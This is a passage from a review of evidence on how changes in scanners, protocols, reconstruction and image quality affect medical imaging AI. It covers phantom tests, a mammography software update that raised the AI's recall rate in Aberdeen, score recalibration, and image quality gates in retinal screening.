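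All three aneurysms were too small for the product's US clearance at the time, which covered only aneurysms above 5 mm. The hospital used it under a European approval that had no size limit. In January 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared a newer version for aneurysms of 3 mm or larger, which would include the two 4 mm ones. In a test on 544 cases from six US sites, that version had a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 91.6%. The maker had excluded technically inadequate scans from the earlier version's test, including those with motion or severe metal artifacts, but this time it excluded only scans with an inadequate field of view. The FDA summary breaks the cases down by scanner maker, slice thickness and protocol, but not by dose or reconstruction method, so it does not show whether the newer version is more consistent under the changes tested in Berlin.

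*Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection with varying dose* (2025) discloses that three members of the team hold shares in PhantomX, which makes the phantom, and that one of the three works there part-time.

### Kernel, noise and slice thickness

The Berlin test counted aneurysms found or missed, but a change in the image can also affect measurements. In the preprint *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, Soliman (2026) examined both effects with an open-source lung nodule detector. The scans came from a large US screening trial and had both a soft and a sharp reconstruction of the same raw data.

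For the 155 nodules the detector found in both versions, the measured diameter differed by 0.27 mm on average. Eight nodules (5.2%) crossed the 6 mm or 8 mm threshold at which the Fleischner guidelines change the recommended follow-up. The shifts went in both directions, so some patients would have had too much follow-up and others too little.

A shift of 0.27 mm can change a nodule's category only if the nodule is near a threshold. In a larger set of 367 nodules from 110 patients, 12% of those between 6 and 10 mm changed category (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%), and none of those above 10 mm did. Soliman counted a category change in this set only if the diameter changed by more than 0.41 mm, his estimate of the ordinary variation between repeat scans.

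The detector was about equally confident on images made with soft and sharp kernels. But the comparison includes only nodules the detector found in both versions, so it can't show how many nodules the detector would miss if the kernel changed.

Soliman altered about 180 scans from a public collection, changing one property at a time. Added noise lowered the detector's confidence, mostly for nodules under 6 mm, but did not affect the measured diameters. Simulating a different kernel changed the diameters but did not lower confidence. Misses remained rare, so the loss of confidence is only an early warning. If other products behave the same way, a site that lowers its dose should check whether the AI still finds small nodules, and a site that changes kernel should check measurements first.

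The sharp kernel harmed the commercial product in Tianjin far more, so the 5.2% in Soliman's data is a poor guide to how a kernel change would affect another product.

*Beyond Benchmarks*, an earlier preprint (Soliman, 2026), reported that slice thickness affected detection more than noise did. The same detector analysed 21 scans with 126 nodules that at least three radiologists had marked.

| Simulated condition | Nodules found (of 126) | Sensitivity |
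|---|---|---|
| Original scan | 57 | 45.2% |
| Half the dose | 53 | 42.1% |
| A quarter of the dose | 52 | 41.3% |
| 3 mm slices | 52 | 41.3% |
| 5 mm slices | 33 | 26.2% |

With only 21 scans, a difference of four or five nodules could easily be chance. The drop at 5 mm is harder to explain that way. It persisted at every confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so a site could not undo it by changing the threshold. A thick slice averages a small nodule with the air-filled lung above and below it, which makes the nodule fainter. The result supports limits on slice thickness such as the one for Fujifilm's nodule product. The detector also performed poorly on the original scans, and in one patient it found none of ten nodules under any condition.

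### What the header leaves out

A router could enforce a limit on slice thickness or kernel by reading the image header, but it may not detect a change of reconstruction method. Soliman examined phantom scans that a site had reconstructed with filtered back projection and with several strengths of iterative reconstruction. The header listed the kernel as "STANDARD" for all of them.

He then calculated four properties from the pixels: noise, edge sharpness, the balance of fine and coarse detail, and the similarity of neighbouring pixels. A classifier using these properties could tell the phantom reconstructions apart with an AUC of up to 0.995, and could tell kernels apart on real patient scans with an AUC of about 0.95.

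The header can reveal some of these differences, although the paper concludes that it cannot. The phantom scans correctly had the same kernel entry, since only the reconstruction method differed. The soft and sharp patient scans used different kernels, B30f and B80f, which a correctly filled header would show, and nearly all the series at Essen had a kernel entry. A header check could therefore have caught the sharp series in Tianjin, but a check of the kernel entry alone could miss a switch between the two reconstruction methods that affected the aneurysm detector in Berlin. To detect that switch, a site needs another record of the method or a check on the pixels.

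A pixel check would require fewer resources if it worked on every make of scanner. Soliman trained a classifier to separate soft from sharp images using scans from three manufacturers and tested it on a fourth, with AUCs between 0.94 and 0.98. But the classifier used the nodule detector's internal features, and he has not yet shown that the four simpler pixel measures also carry over to a new manufacturer. All these results come from one detector and mostly solid nodules.

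### X-rays altered after the scan

Images can also change after they leave the machine, when software compresses them or a doctor sends a colleague a screenshot. In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested such changes on a research model for detecting fractures of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. They made 43 altered versions of a test set of 640 X-rays, 295 of which showed a fracture. The counts below are calculated from the paper's published accuracy, precision and recall (another name for sensitivity).

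| Images | Accuracy | Missed fractures (of 295) | False alarms (of 345) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.0% | 26 | 25 |
| Blurred (σ = 2) | 76.3% | 27 | 125 |
| Strongest contrast enhancement | 77.0% | 136 | 11 |
| Medium JPEG compression | 86.9% | 54 | 30 |
| Strongest JPEG compression | 76.6% | 26 | 124 |
| Screenshot, 600 pixels wide | 78.1% | 35 | 105 |

Blurring and contrast enhancement lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, but blurring produced five times as many false alarms, which a doctor would probably notice. Contrast enhancement caused five times as many missed fractures, with fewer false alarms than before. Medium compression mostly added misses, while the strongest compression added only false alarms, so a site that tests one level of compression can't assume that the AI will make the same kind of error at another. The paper's text reports accuracy above 81% under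 the strongest compression, but its results table lists the 76.6% shown here.

The contrast enhancement in this test sharpens local detail and can help human readers. A hospital that turned it on in its viewing software and sent the processed images to the AI could improve the picture for the radiologist but make the AI miss more fractures. Lin and colleagues advise using such enhancement only with models trained on enhanced images.

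Standard measures of image quality would not have correctly ranked these changes by their effect on accuracy. The peak signal-to-noise ratio compares an altered image with the original, and a higher value means a closer match. It averaged 37 for the blurred images and 21 for images with mild contrast enhancement, yet the model was more accurate on the enhanced ones, at 82.5%. Across the other kinds of alteration combined, higher quality scores went with higher accuracy. But a clinic could not use this measure to screen out poor images, because it would have no clean originals to compare them with.

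Image changes that hardly trouble a human reader can affect a model. Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests* describes an older test of the model that won a 2017 competition to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays. Researchers rotated, flipped or inverted the images, moved the markers, or adjusted brightness, contrast and resolution. The model then made clinically significant errors on 57% of the images in one dataset. By contrast, the scaphoid model stayed at least 86% accurate when researchers shifted the frame around the bone. Each test used one research model, so neither result predicts how a particular commercial product would behave.

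### When AI makes the image

Scanners increasingly use AI to produce the image as well. A reconstruction network learns to turn noisy or incomplete data into a clean image, which can shorten an MRI scan or lower the radiation dose of a CT scan. Turning on such a network is an acquisition shift for an AI product that analyses the image afterwards.

In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026), who work at the FDA but write in their own names, warn that AI can make images look better without adding information about the patient. As an example, they added an artificial lesion to a brain MRI. When they reconstructed the image from data for a scan four times faster than normal, the lesion was visible with both a conventional method and an AI method. At eight times faster, it disappeared from both. The conventional image looked so poor that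 a radiologist would probably have distrusted it, but the AI image looked good enough for a diagnosis.

The AI image at eight times the speed also had a smaller pixel error than the conventional image at four times the speed, but only the conventional image showed the lesion. A quality gate based on appearance or pixel error would therefore have scored the image without the lesion higher. This single constructed example shows that the failure can happen, but not how often.

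Delfino and colleagues also cite a 2022 study of liver metastases by Jensen and colleagues. Three readers rated the quality of reduced-dose CT images made with AI reconstruction higher on average than that of standard-dose images made with filtered back projection (3.6 against 3.4 out of 5). But they found only 136 of 161 metastases (84.5%) on the AI images, compared with 159 (98.8%) on the standard ones. The study changed the dose and the reconstruction method together, so the lower dose may explain part or all of the drop in detection.

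AI reconstruction can also add findings that aren't real. Delfino and colleagues describe another case in which it produced false signs of cartilage damage in an MRI of a 30-year-old man's hip.

In other tests, AI reconstruction helped. *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology*, a 2025 study, used scans of a chest phantom containing artificial nodules of 3 to 12 mm, taken at doses down to ultra-low levels. The nodule detector did better on images from deep learning reconstruction than on images from filtered back projection. *Improving visibility of small anatomical details* (2026) cites phantom studies in which deep learning reconstruction reduced noise and made simulated lesions in the abdomen easier to detect. One study it cites, on chest CT, also found uneven noise in lung-like textures and a slight loss of low-contrast detail, which could matter for faint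 nodules. A site therefore can't tell in advance whether AI reconstruction will help or harm its detection product.

A site also can't rely on noise measurements to tell whether its AI still finds lesions at a lower dose. With older reconstruction methods, lowering the dose made the image noisier in a predictable way. *Hybrid phantom for lung CT* (2025) notes that this relationship does not hold with newer algorithms, so traditional quality measures are no longer adequate. Checking whether the AI still finds known lesions is slower, but it tests detection directly.

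### Choosing a test method

Phantoms are the best way to isolate a change in dose or scanner, because nobody can ethically scan a patient 126 times. But all 126 Berlin scans were of the same phantom head, so the results are fairly precise for its three aneurysms but can't be generalized much to aneurysms of other shapes or in other places. *Quantitative Evaluation of Low-Dose CT Image Quality Using Deep Learning Reconstruction* (2025) points out that a phantom also lacks the variety of real anatomy and disease, and doesn't breathe or move.

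Researchers can reduce the first problem by adding more lesions. In *Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) put 169 artificial nodules in a chest phantom and tested four AI systems on 1,080 sets of images. The images covered three doses, two kernels and three reconstruction methods.

Simulated changes take less work, and researchers can apply them to thousands of patients' images, but their size may not match that of real changes. Soliman's simulated kernel change moved nodule diameters by about 1 mm, almost four times the 0.27 mm that he measured on real pairs, yet it changed the fine texture of the image only about an eighth as much as the real kernels did. Simulated noise also does not reproduce the noise pattern of a particular scanner. These tests can indicate which changes deserve a closer look, but a site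 should not use them to estimate how many patients a change would affect.

To test a change of kernel without simulation, a site can reconstruct its own patients' raw data once with each kernel. This method can't test a lower dose, a different position or a badly timed breath, so the site needs a phantom or real scans for those.

Closed products make these tests harder. The Berlin team had no test interface for Aidoc's software, so they had to judge its output from coloured heatmaps. Without access to the scores, a site can see that a mark has disappeared but not that the AI's confidence was falling beforehand. A site can still use a phantom with known lesions for a quick check after a scanner update like the one that disturbed the breast screening AI in Aberdeen. It can scan the phantom and compare the marks with earlier ones before the AI analyses another patient's images.

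## Studies of past scans from different machines and protocols

Researchers can use phantoms and altered images to isolate one change, but a hospital can't learn from these tests how many of its patients that change would affect. To find out, researchers run an AI on scans that a service took and read years earlier, then compare its output with the patients' later diagnoses. Much of this evidence comes from breast screening, where services image thousands of women in a standard way and record who turns out to have cancer.

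### The Aberdeen breast screening study

De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, tested Kheiron Medical Technologies' Mia version 2.0.1 on 55,916 screens from the breast screening service around Aberdeen, dated April 2016 to March 2019. The service had found cancer in 450 of them. All the screens came from five machines of the same model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, and the team initially knew of no differences between them. Mia gives each woman a score from 0 to 1, and Kheiron had set the operating threshold at 0.1117.

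At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the service's actual recall rate of 5.0% and the UK standard of below 9%. Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, and flagged 438 of the 450 cancers, but the threshold was far too low for these images. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on mammograms from four manufacturers, including Hologic, and Mia's earlier calibration had included an older Hologic model, but nobody had evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions. A hospital that checked only whether Mia worked with Hologic machines would have missed this gap.

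The team gave Kheiron 16,204 screens with known outcomes, including those of 200 women with cancer, and Kheiron returned a threshold of 0.2938. At this threshold, the recall rate on four of the machines jumped partway through the study, on a different date for each machine, although Mia had not changed. The researchers checked the image headers, which record the mammography machine's software version, and found that the jumps coincided with an update from version 1.7 to 1.8.

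Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% on version 1.7 and between 23.8% and 38.6% on version 1.8. The first human reader's monthly rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the update and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it, and that reader's sensitivity and specificity both rose slightly. A service that relied on its radiologists to notice a harmful change in the images would probably have missed this one.

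The staggered dates are good evidence that the update caused the jump. If the women coming for screening had changed, the jump would probably have appeared on the machines at the same time and the first reader's recall rate would have moved too. The update included several enhancements that could affect the image, so the study doesn't establish which part was responsible.

Kheiron then set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. The service had found so few cancers since the update that the team had to supply 35 more cases from one machine. On the 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used for calibration, the results were:

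| | Cancers found (of 303) | Women recalled | Recall rate | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 298 | 21,929 | 48.3% | 52.1% |
| Mia, two new thresholds | 277 | 5,896 | 13.0% | 87.6% |
| First human reader | 261 | 2,446 | 5.4% | 95.2% |

With the new thresholds, Mia made 16,033 fewer recalls but missed 21 more cancers, or about 760 recalls avoided for each additional cancer missed. Few services would recall that many women to find one more cancer. But even after recalibration, Mia recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader.

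The 303 cancers are only those that routine screening found. Another 138 women developed cancer between screening rounds, and Mia would have recalled 47 of them. An AI that flags 13% of all women would flag about 18 of those 138 by chance. Mia also flagged 15 of 56 women whose mammograms showed no visible lesion even in hindsight, and a radiologist might well have dismissed those flags. Screening with Mia would therefore probably find fewer than 47 extra cancers in practice.

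Recalibrating in this way is slow because it depends on confirmed diagnoses. At Aberdeen's rate of 8 cancers per 1,000 screens, finding 200 cancers takes about 25,000 screens, or 16 months of Aberdeen's entire intake. The 2023 study notes that many centres would struggle to gather enough data or would lack the expertise to reset a threshold themselves. It suggests a national framework with representative datasets for setting thresholds.

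### Live use in Aberdeen and the UK trial

The same service used a newer version of Mia, version 3, in live screening from February to October 2023. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this evaluation, called GEMINI. Because of the earlier findings, the service paused all hardware and software changes to its mammography machines during the study.

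The machines were by then running software version 1.10. Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia before the start, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team used thresholds derived from the earlier Aberdeen data. Mia recalled 14.6% of the women, compared with 13.0% in the first study. The GEMINI paper suggests natural variation or the machines' newer software as the reason, and the newer version of Mia may also have contributed. The old thresholds still worked fairly well, but because of the pause, GEMINI did not test what happens when an update arrives during live use.

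Two readers examined each mammogram as usual, without seeing the output of the AI system Mia. Mia flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had decided not to recall, and two or three senior readers looked at those mammograms again with the regions Mia found suspicious outlined. They recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading.

The senior readers overrode Mia in the other 1,290 cases (95.9%). In over half of these, comparison with an earlier mammogram showed no notable change, and Mia does not use earlier mammograms. Most reviews took 30 seconds or less, including three that led to a cancer diagnosis. The high override rate seems reasonable given that only 11 of the 1,345 flagged women turned out to have cancer. However, nobody yet knows how many of the overrides were wrong, because the three-year follow-up for later cancers is incomplete.

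GEMINI analysed 10,889 (63%) of the 17,421 women who attended. A coding error in an old IT system stopped 4,992 women's images from reaching the AI, Mia, and another 1,260 examinations fell outside the product's intended use. No woman missed a reading as a result, because two people were already reading every mammogram. GEMINI's simulations suggest that replacing some second readings with Mia could cut human readings by up to 31%, but a service that did this would need enough second readers for women whose images the AI can't process.

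The University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?* describes a follow-up trial across the UK, due to start in autumn 2025, that will test several AI products on 660,000 women. According to the same page, the UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI for the national breast screening programme because the evidence is insufficient. If the trial pauses machine updates as GEMINI did, it will not show how updates affect the products in ordinary use.

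### Correcting scores without waiting for diagnoses

The 2023 method from Roschewitz and colleagues matches scores from two machines by rank, which avoids the long wait for confirmed cancers. For each machine, the software first calculates F, the share of scores at or below each value, and fills the gaps between recorded scores with straight lines. It then replaces a new patient's score s with s′ = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s)) and compares the result with the original threshold. In an invented example with numbers close to Aberdeen's thresholds, the software changes a score of 0.43 to 0.27 if 0.43 is higher than 87% of scores after an update and 0.27 was higher than 87% of scores before it.

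For stable results, the method needs about 250 cases from the new machine and about 1,000 from the old one. The 2023 paper notes that many screening sites collect 500 cases within days. However, the software corrects each machine separately. Aberdeen averaged about 360 screens a week across five machines, or roughly 70 per machine, so an average machine there would take three to four weeks to reach 250 cases.

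The correction also lags behind a software update. In the simulated update, the researchers assumed 250 cases a week and recalculated the correction from the previous two weeks' images. In the first week after the update, the correction was still based entirely on old images, and in the second week it was based on half old and half new images. A service would have to decide in advance whether to withhold the AI's results during those two weeks.

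Because the method keeps the share of flagged patients roughly constant, it lowers sensitivity when the disease becomes more common. In the earlier example of an AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, suppose the prevalence rises from 5% to 10%. The AI should then flag 18% of patients, but the correction would hold the share at 14%. If the scores follow two normal curves of equal spread, sensitivity would fall to about 85%, and the AI would miss about 15 of every 100 patients with the disease instead of 10.

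In screening, the same mistake does less harm because most flagged people are healthy. If the number of cancers in the Aberdeen test data had doubled, Mia's recall rate would have risen by only about half a percentage point, so the correction would have had only a small increase to remove. The mistake can do more harm in a clinic where disease is common.

Other differences between patients can mislead the method. If one mobile unit starts to visit an area with older women, scores from that unit may rightly rise, and the correction would remove the rise. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend tracking patients' characteristics alongside the scores and waiting a few days before applying a correction, so that a person can look for other causes. If the new prevalence is known, the service can first resample the old cases to match it.

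The 2024 method from Roschewitz and colleagues would help with this check, but it can't confirm that a machine is responsible, because it puts changes in the mix of male and female patients in the same category as changes of scanner. On chest X-rays, its test of the AI's outputs caught fewer than 5% of the changes in that mix. A service therefore still needs its own records of who was screened and when each machine changed.

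### Exposure, compression and image quality

The Aberdeen update affected every image a machine produced, but some settings also vary from one woman to the next. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (Lotter et al., 2025) examined seven variables from the acquisition protocol and the examination, including the machine version, X-ray exposure, compression force and breast thickness. The study used 28,278 mammograms taken at one US health system between 2010 and 2019, with 324 cancers diagnosed within a year. The AI combined the best models from a public competition, the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, and was not a commercial product.

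AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* gives the overall accuracy. The AI had a sensitivity and specificity of 76.9% each, compared with 79.3% and 88.7% for the radiologists. The settings went with differences of up to 10% in sensitivity and 5% in specificity, but not always the same differences for the AI and the radiologists:

| Higher setting | AI specificity | Radiologist specificity |
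|---|---|---|
| X-ray exposure | 4.5% lower per standard deviation | No clear change (p = 0.44) |
| Compression force | No clear change (p = 0.60) | 1.3% lower per standard deviation |
| Tube voltage | Slightly higher | Slightly higher |

The lower specificity could come from the breast, the exposure or both, because mammography machines usually give more exposure to a thicker or denser breast, and dense tissue is harder to read. Lotter and colleagues adjusted for several clinical factors, but adjustment can only remove differences that the records capture well. The finding therefore does not show that lowering the exposure would make the AI more accurate.

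Radiologists read the same mammograms, and their specificity did not clearly change with exposure. This is weak evidence that difficult breasts aren't the whole explanation, since the radiologists should have struggled with them as well. But some tissue may confuse an AI more than a person, especially if the person can compare it with an earlier mammogram. The finding is useful for deciding which images to check during acceptance testing, but it doesn't justify changing the exposure.

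Degrading a mammogram on a computer avoids this problem, because the breast stays the same. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center presented such a test at a conference in February 2025, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* (2025). Her team altered 80 mammograms, half of them with cancer, by reducing sharpness, raising or lowering contrast, or adding either of two kinds of noise. One version of each problem was just good enough for radiologists to accept, and another was realistic but unacceptable. Thirteen breast radiologists and two unnamed commercial AI systems read the images, with these AUCs:

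| Image quality | Radiologists | AI system A | AI system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Acceptable | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Unacceptable | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.87 |

Both AI systems lost accuracy on images that radiologists considered acceptable. A quality gate that only stops images a radiologist would reject may therefore be too lenient for an AI. On the unacceptable images, the radiologists made the same recall decision as on the originals 82% of the time, compared with 68% for system A and 78% for system B. The gap between system B and the radiologists could easily be due to chance.

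System B was still more accurate on unacceptable images than the radiologists were on the originals, so withholding its output on every poor image could have done more harm than good. The size of the fall in accuracy is therefore not enough to decide which reader to trust. The study had only 80 cases, half of them cancers, so the AUCs are a rough guide to how these systems would perform in screening.

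Radiologists' opinions of an image also differ from their accuracy in reading it. In *How does image quality affect radiologists' perceived ability for image interpretation*, Boita, van Engen and colleagues (2021) degraded 45 mammograms with the same five problems to study how well radiologists felt they could read them. In Verboom's test, the radiologists' AUC stayed at 0.76 even on images of unacceptable quality.

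The remedy also differs from Aberdeen's, where Mia still ranked women well and new thresholds corrected most of the excess recalls. In Verboom's test the AUCs fell, so recalibration would not be enough. A service would need to get better images or rely on human readers.

### Separating the scanner from the hospital

Comparisons between hospitals are harder to interpret than comparisons within one service. *Impact of Imaging Acquisition and Protocol Variability on Artificial Intelligence Model Performance* (Zhu, Ozkara and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2019 competition run by the American Society of Functional Neuroradiology. Four teams had built models to detect bleeding, stroke and mass effect (pressure on the brain, for example from a tumour) on 1,177 head CT scans from five institutions. The models also classified whether a brain looked normal for the patient's age.

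Accuracy differed by scanner manufacturer for bleeding and stroke, but not for mass effect or normality. Thinner slices were associated with higher accuracy for bleeding and mass effect. Scan mode made no clear difference to any task. The choice of AI model had the most consistent influence, across all four tasks. A hospital choosing between products should therefore compare them on its own scans before considering which scanner best suits one of them.

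Zhu and colleagues had to leave the institution out of their analysis because it overlapped too closely with the manufacturer, so their manufacturer result is weaker than it looks. If a hospital uses mostly one make of scanner, an apparent scanner effect may come from its patients, its staff or the rest of its acquisition protocol.

Differences in the mix of disease alone can produce a large gap in detection rates between hospitals. Suppose an AI finds 95% of large bleeds and 60% of small ones on any scanner. In a hospital where 80% of bleeds are large, it finds 88% overall. In a hospital where 40% are large, it finds 74%. If the two hospitals use different makes of scanner, a simple comparison would make this gap of 14 percentage points look like an effect of the scanner. Recording the size of each bleed would let researchers correct for this difference, but not for others between the hospitals.

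The competition models also detected disease poorly, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.59, close to guessing, and none came from a company. A setting that affects such a model may matter more or less for a product that works well. The result on slice thickness is more believable than the one on manufacturers because it fits with Soliman's tests, in which thicker slices hid small lung nodules in the same patients.

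The Aberdeen design is better for a site that wants to know how its own equipment affects an AI. Each machine was compared with itself before and after the update, the machines changed on different dates, and human readers saw the same images as the AI. A service with several machines can do this deliberately by updating one first and waiting a few weeks to update the others. At 70 screens a week, a rise in the AI's recall rate from 11% to 30% would mean about 21 flagged women a week instead of 8, which staff would probably notice within two weeks. A smaller shift would take longer to distinguish from chance.

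## Field studies of image quality checks at the time of capture

Studies of past scans can't show whether a quality check leads to a better image, because those scans can't be retaken. Most field evidence on checks at the time of capture comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's small blood vessels caused by diabetes. Clinics without an eye specialist may have only the software to read images on site.

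### How often photographs fail

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede and colleagues at Google, 2020) describes how nurses in 11 clinics in Thailand used the company's software in 2018 and 2019. In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Few clinics had a room that staff could darken, and pupils shrink in bright light, which makes the retina harder to photograph. Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist, often at another site on another day. Some nurses believed they could read images that the software had rejected, and they lost time retaking or editing them.

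Tran, Estevez and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, reviewed 18 studies published between 2018 and 2023. They report that 3% to 24% of images were ungradable, but this range comes from only three of the studies, and others in the review fall outside it. In a Taiwanese hospital, 31% of 1,432 photographs were not good enough for the software, even though a trained technician took all of them in a dark room. In a German general practice study, the software rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist rejected 16%.

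The German study used EyeArt version 2.1.0. A US trial used the same version at primary care sites, where most operators had never photographed a retina, and obtained usable images 90% of the time on the first attempt. When staff could give eye drops to widen the pupil if needed, the rate rose to 97%, close to the 98% at eye clinics. The two studies may not have counted failures in the same way, but the gap between their results is too large to be due to the software alone. A clinic therefore has to measure its failure rate with its own camera, room and patients rather than rely on a product's published figures.

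### A Danish study in which the software rejected nothing

A low rejection rate can also mean that the check doesn't work. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) covers 183 patients with type 2 diabetes at ten Danish general practices between March 2022 and June 2023. Practice staff photographed the patients' eyes without eye drops and ran the images through RetinaLyze (version not given). The software counts red spots on the retina and returns green for none, yellow for a few, red for more than three, and grey if the image quality is insufficient. About six weeks later, an eye clinic photographed the same patients with drops, and two ophthalmologists graded those images.

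The software never returned a grey result. At least one of two specialists in image quality later judged 68 of the practices' images (18.6%) ungradable. The specialists disagreed on 10.8% of the images, and both rejected about 8%, or roughly 28. The true failure rate is therefore uncertain, but the software analysed even the images that both specialists considered ungradable.

The practice staff didn't catch these images either. They had been taught to check each picture themselves, but also that the software would detect poor ones. The camera showed each photograph for two seconds, and staff had to reopen it to look more closely. In a related study, some staff said they had relied on the software instead of checking quality themselves. This is a form of automation bias, in which people stop checking because an automated system hasn't flagged a problem.

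Krogh and colleagues calculated accuracy with and without the ungradable images. The last column below shows the difference between the two sets of results.

| | All 336 images | 274 gradable | 62 ungradable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy, AI positive | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Retinopathy, AI negative | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| No retinopathy, AI positive | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| No retinopathy, AI negative | 286 | 230 | 56 |
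| Sensitivity | 74% | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 90% | 89% | 97% |

The rise in sensitivity from 74% to 80% depends on removing four diseased eyes, two of which the AI had missed. The study had too few cases to establish how much poor image quality harms detection. But the pattern is plausible for software that counts red spots, because blur can hide them. The AI flagged 6% of the ungradable images and 15% of the gradable ones, although this difference could also be due to chance.

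Overall accuracy would have been a misleading measure of the AI's performance. The AI was right on 58 of the 62 ungradable images (94%) and 242 of the 274 gradable ones (88%). Most patients had no retinopathy, so software that detects no disease in a blurred image is usually right. A clinic that audited overall accuracy might conclude that it needed no image quality check, even though the AI missed half of the diseased eyes in the poor images.

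As in the invented clinic with 1,000 patients, the published accuracy depends on how the researchers count the 62 ungradable images:

| Treatment of the 62 ungradable images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Use the AI's answer | 74% | 90% |
| Leave them out | 80% | 89% |
| Count them as negative | 63% | 91% |
| Count them as positive | 84% | 73% |

If the clinics referred every patient with an ungradable image, the last row would apply. Published studies more often exclude such images. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (Luo and Wang, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of AI for age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision. Most of the studies excluded ungradable images, one counted them as needing referral, and another treated them as a separate class. The review's pooled sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 93% therefore apply mostly to patients with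 gradable images. In the Danish study, 20 of the 183 patients had no gradable image of either eye.

RetinaLyze has been on sale since 2013 and uses an older kind of machine learning, so newer products may perform better. The Danish study excluded people over 70, who tend to be harder to photograph, so a practice that screened everyone might get more poor-quality images.

### When a gate is too strict

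A hospital study in Mexico City tested retinal AI software without an image quality gate. Camacho-García-Formentí, Baylón-Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Synergistic AI-resident approach achieves superior diagnostic accuracy in tertiary ophthalmic care*, used retinIA version 3.3.1 on 435 new patients in February and March 2024. Several of the researchers work for PROSPERiA, which makes retinIA. Among other things, the software measures the hollow in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, because a large hollow can be a sign of glaucoma.

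The quality gate allowed this measurement in only 61.6% of patients. Three ophthalmologists could all make the measurement from the photographs in 78.6%, and first-year residents who examined the patients in person recorded it in 95.4%. When the researchers turned the gate off, the AI produced a measurement for 96.8%.

Without the quality check, the AI's sensitivity for suspected glaucoma was 67.4% on images of sufficient quality and 66.7% on the others. Its specificity was lower on the others, at 80.3% compared with 91.0%. In this sample, the check therefore mainly prevented false alarms rather than a drop in sensitivity, and it left more than a third of patients without the AI's help.

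That isn't a good enough reason to remove the gate. Without it, about 79 patients would have received an AI measurement that nobody could check, because not all the ophthalmologists had been able to make one themselves. This group probably includes the worst images. As a compromise, a positive result from a doubtful image could move a patient up the referral queue, but clinicians should not send anyone home because of a negative one.

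### How to build a quality gate

*Retinograd-AI* (Naik, Al-Khuzaei and colleagues, 2025) describes a quality check for autofluorescence images, which record the faint glow of the retina under blue light. It was built for patients with inherited retinal diseases at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The developers first needed examples of good and bad images, so three graders divided 2,445 images between them and labelled each one using written criteria. In a gradable image, the optic disc had to be clear, the main blood vessels visible over more than three-quarters of their extent, and the central retina not obscured by shadow.

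Automatic labels would save graders the work of labeling images, but simple ones may not measure what a grader needs to see, since a sharp image can still show the wrong part of the retina. Naik and colleagues compared their graders' labels with two standard measures, one of signal relative to noise and one of how natural an image looks, and neither agreed well with the graders.

A network trained on the labels then gives each new image a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a decision. On 133 test images, Retinograd-AI passed 104 of 112 gradable images and stopped 17 of 21 ungradable ones. It therefore rejected 7% of the gradable images and passed 19% of the ungradable ones, and moving the cut-off to lower one of these rates usually raises the other. Its accuracy was 91%, but passing every image would have scored 84%, because that was the share of gradable images in the test set.

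When an image fails the check, the operator needs to know what to change. In the Danish protocol, staff darkened the room and waited at least 20 seconds between photographs so that the pupil could recover from the flash. Other faults need different fixes, such as cleaning the lens or giving eye drops. Retinograd-AI can't show why an image failed, so an operator who used it would have to work out the cause. An operator who knows only that the image must be retaken may repeat the same fault.

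The number of retakes also has to be limited. Tran and colleagues cite a study in which operators made between one and five attempts, and the Danish protocol told staff to retake poor images without setting a maximum. Repeated attempts take time and give a bad image more chances to pass. Suppose a patient's cataract makes every picture unreadable, and the gate passes 19% of bad images, as Retinograd-AI did. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one picture would pass would be 47% after three attempts and 65% after five. The real risk is probably lower, because pictures of the same eye tend to get similar scores. Still, it would be safer to allow two or three attempts, change something before each one, and keep all the pictures. Tran and colleagues list systems that overwrite earlier attempts among the obstacles to using AI.

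Patients whose images still fail need an examination by a person, and someone has to make sure they get it. Tran and colleagues describe a US clinic where 51 of the 92 patients whom the AI referred (55%) attended a follow-up appointment within 12 months, compared with 19% in an earlier group. Almost half still did not attend. If a clinic records a failed image as "referred" and closes the case, many of these patients could miss the examination they need.

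### Judging an image by its appearance or by the diagnosis

The gates described so far use people's opinions of whether an image is readable. In prostate MRI, by contrast, researchers have tested a quality score against cancer detection.

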